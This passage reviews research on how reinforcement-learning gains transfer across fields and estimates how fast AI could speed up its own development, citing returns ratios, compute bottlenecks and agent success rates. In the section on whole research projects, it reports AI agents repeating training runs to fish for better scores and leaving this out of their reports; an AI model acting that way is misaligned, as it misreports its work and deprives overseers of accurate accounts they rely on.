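Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that the gains of most that were good at mathematics had not carried over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained Alibaba's 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B in two ways on the same mathematics problems. They trained one version by rewarding correct answers. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming problems and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. They trained the other version to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. It also improved a great deal at mathematics, but its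 score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the starting model and a set of mathematics problems from that study, and found more losses. They also trained Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 in the same way. The table shows scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

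| Kind of task | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

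In science, planning and tool use, one model improved and the other got worse. Whether mathematics helps with planning therefore depends on what the model had already learned. Getting better at mathematics shouldn't make a purely compact model worse at other tasks, and it shouldn't affect other tasks at all in a model made up of purely separate specialists.

Transfer seems most reliable between mathematics and programming. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Those trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 percentage points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. Those trained only on programming gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. But models trained on either or both gained nothing on questions about law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a difference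 in structure, since solutions in mathematics and programming follow strict logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected statements.

Across all 18 models, scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Changes outside the training fields ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 28. Eight of the models got worse even in their own fields, so the averages partly reflect training that didn't work. Hu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which they trained one small model separately on mathematics, on programming and on other subjects. None of the three versions improved significantly overall outside its own field, although the one trained on mathematics got better at programming.

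The direction of transfer is less certain. In *Breaking Barriers*, training on non-mathematical subjects also helped with mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the accuracy that statistical theory guarantees on new problems. It found that training on mathematics helped in every other field, by up to 25.9 points, but training in other fields did little for performance in mathematics or slightly reduced it. Transfer was weakest for writing database queries.

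### New skills or better use of old ones

When a model trained on one kind of task also improves at another, it may have learned a new skill that applies to both, or the training may have led it to use abilities it already had.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one version on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They trained another on ordinary conversation, using a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, to score its replies.

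| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Conversation practice improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. Conversation is unlikely to teach that much mathematics, so it's more likely that pretraining had already given the model most of the ability and that almost any sensible practice made it more dependable. The gains came from better reasoning as well as better presentation of answers, since the share of mathematics problems that the model failed through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Most of the improvement in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which also suggests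 that the training drew on ability the model already had.

Cheng and colleagues tested this idea by letting models try each problem many times. On a 2024 mathematics competition, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single try from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the untrained version solved 90% of the problems and the trained version only 83%. Training had made the model much better at finding a solution quickly, but it could no longer solve some problems even with many tries.

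The result differed for BoxNet, a task that the untrained model could rarely do. Training on mathematics raised its success rate within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. This looks more like a new ability, though training could also have raised the rate by making a rare method more common. If a model finds a working method once in 10,000 tries, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries. If training makes that method ten times as common, the chance rises to about 64%.

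Cheng and colleagues explain both results by treating reasoning as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more common and suppresses the rest, and these preferences spread to problems that the network represents in a similar way. For example, suppose a model uses direct calculation 50% of the time, systematic search 30% and rough estimation 20%, and only calculation and search work on its mathematics problems. As training continued, these shares would approach 62.5% for calculation, 37.5% for search and zero for estimation. In the limit, the model would be better at a related task that requires search but would fail completely at one that requires estimation.

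In this account, strategies are shared across fields but separate from one another. The researchers also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. After training, the average number of different strategies used in up to 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the untrained model couldn't have used them.

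### What carries over best

The most useful things to learn may be general work habits. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. One benchmark involves building complete systems, which can take hours, and its tasks are longer and larger than any in the training. The model finished five of the 20 tasks, up from one before the training.

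The original model usually came close even when it failed. On a benchmark that asks for new features in existing programs, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the relevant checks. Mehta and colleagues compared the two versions on tasks that only the trained one completed. The trained version implemented every requirement, wrote tests based on the request instead of its own code, and made sure that existing features still worked. They describe what carried over as "a way of finishing work". The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. All six benchmarks involve work at a computer, mostly programming, but the researchers also cite earlier work by their group in which practice at office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%.

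In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models practised mathematical proofs with access to textbooks. Models that had to find the relevant passages themselves became better at looking up and applying information on other subjects. Models given fixed passages became worse than the original model at looking up information. Both kinds got worse at carrying out procedures step by step.

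These habits resemble the general processes in process overlap theory, since better habits improve performance on many tasks. They don't help when failure has another cause, such as missing knowledge or poor eyesight.

### The unevenness that remains

By late 2026, the best models could solve research problems in mathematics but still made mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 simple prompts in groups of four similar ones. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

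The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and similar questions, the average fell to 86%. Some drop is unavoidable, because an AI that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text or symbols. Reasoning is about the most general method such a model has, but it evidently can't make up for details the model failed to see in the picture, so vision is a bottleneck for these tasks.

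The exam can't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that produced them. At least one of five models had to fail each original question in at least one of four tries, and the failure had to seem absurd. A test made up of optical illusions could make human vision look equally bad. Still, an intelligence that used one general method for everything would be very unlikely to find questions about mugs harder than theorems.

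Another kind of unevenness bears more directly on self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers a computer can check and open-ended ones. They ask whether progress on tasks with plenty of good data carries over to tasks where such data is hard to collect. If it does, AI that improves itself on checkable problems could become superintelligent in general. Otherwise, a lack of real-world data could hold it back in some fields however fast it advanced in others.

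The small-scale experiment by Yin and colleagues gives a partial answer. Mathematics practice produced 45% of the gain from conversation practice on one conversation benchmark and 71% on the other. Much of the improvement therefore carried over from checkable to open-ended tasks, but the rest required a reward for good conversation. An AI judge scored both benchmarks, and a response can score well without being useful. The strongest models also show signs of the gap. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most user feedback was negative too.

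### Narrow rules inside trained models

Test scores can't show whether a model solves a problem with a general procedure or with many special rules. To find out, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have studied how models do arithmetic, where the general procedure is short and well known.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It first memorised the examples, then, after much more training, developed an algorithm that turned each number into an angle and added the angles. Nobody had programmed this method, so ordinary training can produce a compact procedure, at least in a network with only one task to learn.

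General language models look messier. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several of them do simple arithmetic and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each make certain answers more likely. For 47 + 35, one rule might favour answers between 75 and 90 and another might favour answers that end in 2. Only 82 satisfies both. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path, worked out its last digit along another, and combined the results.

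This looks like ensemble intelligence on a small scale, but the parts can work on more than one kind of task. The component in Claude that handled the last digit was also active when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. Claude therefore used one narrow rule in quite different contexts, and improving that rule would have helped in all of them.

The number of procedures in a model also depends on the level of description. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that several mid-sized models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by something like rotation, as Nanda's small network did. So rules that look unrelated when neurons are examined one at a time may be parts of a more orderly method. These findings show what training can produce, but they don't settle how the strongest systems reason, because all these models are far weaker than the best ones of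 late 2026 and arithmetic is a small part of what language models do.

### A simple recipe with a composite result

Present-day AI combines features of both of DragonGod's models. One short training recipe works in almost every field, but the trained model has many parts, some of which serve many fields and some only one or two. It is closest to an ensemble of specialists made by one general process, but the specialists share much more than DragonGod supposed.

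Even limited sharing makes a great difference to the amount of work. Suppose there are ten fields, and a month of training in one field raises its score by 10 points and every other field's score by some fraction of that. If gains simply add up, the time needed to raise all ten by 10 points is:

| Share of the gain that reaches each other field | Months of training |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1 |
| Half | 1.8 |
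| A tenth | 5.3 |
| None | 10 |
| A loss of a twentieth | 18 |

If half of the gain in one field carries over to the others, improving ten fields takes less than twice as long as improving one, so most of the penalty for having separate parts disappears. But if training in each field slightly damages the others, the penalty nearly doubles. The experiments found both effects, sometimes in the same model. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing several kinds of training, as Yin and colleagues did when they replaced half of the mathematics prompts with conversation, with almost no loss in mathematics.

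This counts against the premise that gains in an ensemble stay in one field. It is much weaker evidence about the hard intelligence hypothesis, which concerns how much effort the next gain takes rather than how widely a gain spreads. If reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities from pretraining, its returns will fall once the model uses those abilities regularly. Further progress will then require better pretraining, new data or practice that teaches something new, all of which can take a lot of work even if the training recipe is short.

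Which fields an AI improves in also matters for an intelligence explosion. Improvement carries over between mathematics and programming more reliably than between most pairs of fields. Computers can check answers in both fields, which together make up a large part of AI research. An AI could therefore get much better at that part of the research while remaining poor at law or at counting objects. Weakness at open-ended work would be more serious, because researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether a surprising result means anything.

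## How much AI research yields, and which parts of it AI can do

Whether AI can speed up its own development depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. Researchers can estimate this without knowing how intelligence works, by comparing growth in effort with growth in results.

### The returns ratio

The returns ratio, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. If the total rises from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 and the software becomes four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice and r is 2. If the software becomes 1.4 times as efficient, which is half a doubling, r is 0.5.

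Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which then more than doubles the effort, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

In Jones's model of research, r equals λ/β when effort grows steadily, where λ captures duplicated effort and β captures ideas getting harder to find. The growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, so r and p are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Ord uses the letter r for this exponent, which differs from λ/β except at the threshold.

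Since p = 1 + β·(r − 1), r alone doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With λ = 0.14 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes only 3% less time.

### Estimates of the ratio

From 1971 to 2014, chip performance doubled 21 times while the industry's research effort doubled slightly more than four times, a ratio of about 5. Software's ratio is closer to the threshold. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Their estimates for other software were mostly higher, at about 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson drew on this evidence in 2025 and concluded that self-improving software could well overcome diminishing returns.

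In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio r in AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 1 is a little under 60%. They combined the range with guesses about the initial speedup from automation and the distance to the limits of software, and gave about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The 2026 model of the wider economy by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also measures AI by its efficiency, but gains in other fields can compensate for a low r in software.

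These ranges are wide partly because nobody knows what to count as research effort. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold a year, which is 1.6 doublings of efficiency. If effort is measured by the number of researchers, and that number doubles every year, r is about 1.6, which would point to an explosion. But the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings. If effort is measured by computation for experiments, and that has grown as fast, r is only about 0.7, which would point to a slowdown.

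The threefold figure is also hard to interpret, because some of it probably comes from ideas like the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. An AI confined to a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains.

As with the growth exponent, whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 matters less for a moderate explosion than it seems to. Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at 100% a year. A thousandfold rise then takes 8.3 years if r is 0.9 and 5.8 years if r is 1.1. Efficiency heads for infinity only in the second case, but over this range the starting speed matters at least as much as r. Ord stresses that behaviour near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences, while the available measurements are rough.

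All these estimates concern efficiency, so they describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in how clever each AI is. Ord argues that even unlimited efficiency might not make AI better than people at tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

All the copies of an AI researcher that a company runs share one supply of computing power for experiments. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone therefore depends on how far extra labour can make up for limited computing power.

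Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research output, however much labour is added. The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and computing power doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

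| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of researchers to computing power changed with their relative prices. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that limited computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the best current models, the elasticity was about zero, which would make an explosion based on software alone impossible.

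The estimates conflict because the price of computation has fallen while leading models have grown. A given budget buys far more operations than it did in 2014, but not necessarily more experiments at the scale of the leading models. The data is too limited to determine which measure is right, because it covers only four companies and a decade in which staff and computing power mostly grew together.

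Davidson argues against treating computation as a tight limit, because researchers can test many ideas on small models, and a cleverer researcher learns more from each experiment or avoids useless ones. These are good reasons to doubt an elasticity near zero. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a small experiment could have missed most of it.

Better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, both inputs double and σ stops mattering. Whether growth is explosive then depends on r again. But if a useful experiment has to be about as large as the company's largest possible training run, better algorithms improve the resulting models without increasing the number of experiments. So the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to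 be for researchers to learn something new from it.

The companies' own evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per researcher who runs them had reached a record in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the rise coincided with both greater use of AI agents and more available computing power, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The article adds that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

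In November OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answers in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. For a rough estimate, assume σ = 1 and that losing the agents, 30% of the computing power or 40% of the people would each reduce research output by the same amount. Computing power then has a weight of about 0.59 and people about 0.41, and the agents raise research output by about 23%. These researchers apparently valued computing power slightly more than colleagues, though answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence.

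### Which jobs AI can do

AI research is itself a collection of components, and OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete some of them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks.

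The results differ greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others, and they may overlap.

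| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

An AI that can do most individual tasks may still be unable to do research alone. If a project required an agent to build one training environment, launch one run and monitor it, and failures at each step were independent, the agent would complete all three steps without help only about 8% of the time. A person can step in when an agent fails, so agents with these success rates can be very useful long before they can replace anyone.

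The rise in the agents' success rate since March may overstate or understate their improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and stopped giving them the others, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. But the agents may have improved more than the rise indicates if researchers started giving them harder tasks.

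Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, entirely to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, the pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety monitoring researchers still attributed all the ideas they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

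### Whole research projects

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do every step of a research project by giving agents a problem that people had already solved (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to invent a training method to match one in a recent human paper. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on one AI chip, or the equivalent on several, and no internet access.

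On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task. Sol seems to have adapted existing methods instead of finding a new one. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned the repetitions in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. A company that relied on such agents would need people to check everything, which would use up much of the time saved.

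Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

This comparison is demanding because researchers publish the methods that work. Many human teams trying to invent a training method with the same budget would also have failed, and one problem can't show how often an AI would succeed across a hundred. Still, other tests of complete work had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who wrote the original studies rejected both results. In November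 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from their jobs.

### How much faster research has become

AI can speed up research without completing projects alone, and the best evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

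After allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true speedup could be from 1.3x to 3x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed very roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the overall improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, they wouldn't imply that the company progressed 12 times as fast, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as quickly may still have to wait for a training run.

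OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. The Russian report says that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although the typical researcher's use of agents grew elevenfold between May and October 2026. The comparison tends to understate the agents' effect, because the two periods overlap and much of the agents' work in those months will show up only in later models. But it gives no sign that progress rises in proportion to the amount of AI labour.

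METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computation or data that might stop progress in the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a major one. It had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

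None of these speedups measures r, because staff, data and computing power were growing throughout. r concerns whether software progress could keep accelerating if the supply of chips were fixed. AI could make research permanently twice as fast without starting an explosion.

### The shortened forecasts

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

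The group mainly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the group's director, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

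They reached these dates in several ways:

- They extended the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, in a straight line. This gives July or September 2027.
- They extended employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which gives the middle of 2028.
- They extended Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated, which gives late 2027.
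- They kept only those runs of their existing model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date is then February 2027, but it moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

The agreement between these methods provides only limited support, because they draw on much of the same evidence, from a short period at one company. The results also depend on the curve used to extrapolate. In the last method, the gain from AI rises from 20% to 70% between two measurements six months apart. If the gain grows by another 50 percentage points in the next six months, research will be 2.2 times as fast in May 2027. If the gain multiplies by 3.5 again, research will be almost 3.5 times as fast. Two uncertain measurements can't show which is more likely.

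The group has often revised its forecasts. It moved its dates later at the end of 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes, but it suggests that the November dates may change too.

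Ramez Naam, whose argument from complexity came up earlier, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks consist of clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier. He compared the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research. Between June and October, the length of task that agents there completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. This is a strong objection to predicting the date of automated research from a chart of task lengths. It is weaker against the November forecasts, which mostly start from how much faster Anthropic's models have improved, though benchmarks are used to measure that too.

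### One lasting bottleneck or several in turn

A large speedup in some jobs and a modest speedup overall is what we would expect from a process with bottlenecks. Suppose that AI makes 45% of research work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, and that the jobs can't replace one another. Research as a whole then goes 1.7 times as fast. If AI gets better only at the jobs it already does well, and does them a thousand times as fast as people, the overall figure rises only to 1.8. It rises much more if AI learns new jobs:

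| Share of the work that AI makes 12 times as fast | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 12 |

These shares are illustrative, and the staff's twelvefold figure is probably too high, but the shares show why the same evidence can support opposite forecasts. Someone who expects the slow jobs to stay slow will think the present speedup is near its limit, while someone who expects AI to learn those jobs one after another will think it is the start of a much steeper rise.

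The failures on complete projects, the low success rates for some kinds of code and the small effect of an elevenfold increase in agent use are all consistent with a bottleneck. The growth in success on longer tasks and Codex's move from carrying out ideas to suggesting some are consistent with a series of bottlenecks being removed one after another. A record of success rates for each type of work over several years would be the most informative evidence. If the rate for building training environments stayed near 29% while the others approached 100%, that job would limit overall progress. Some other part of the work would become the limit if that rate rose as the others had.

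So far the second pattern seems more likely for jobs that consist of thinking and programming. AI has improved at most such jobs within a year or two of first being able to do them, and it doesn't need one algorithm that improves all of them at once. Computation and the months that a large training run takes are different kinds of limits, because a company can't remove them by training an agent to do somebody's job. If AI takes over the rest of the work, these two limits will determine how fast research goes unless better methods also make the experiments smaller and shorter.
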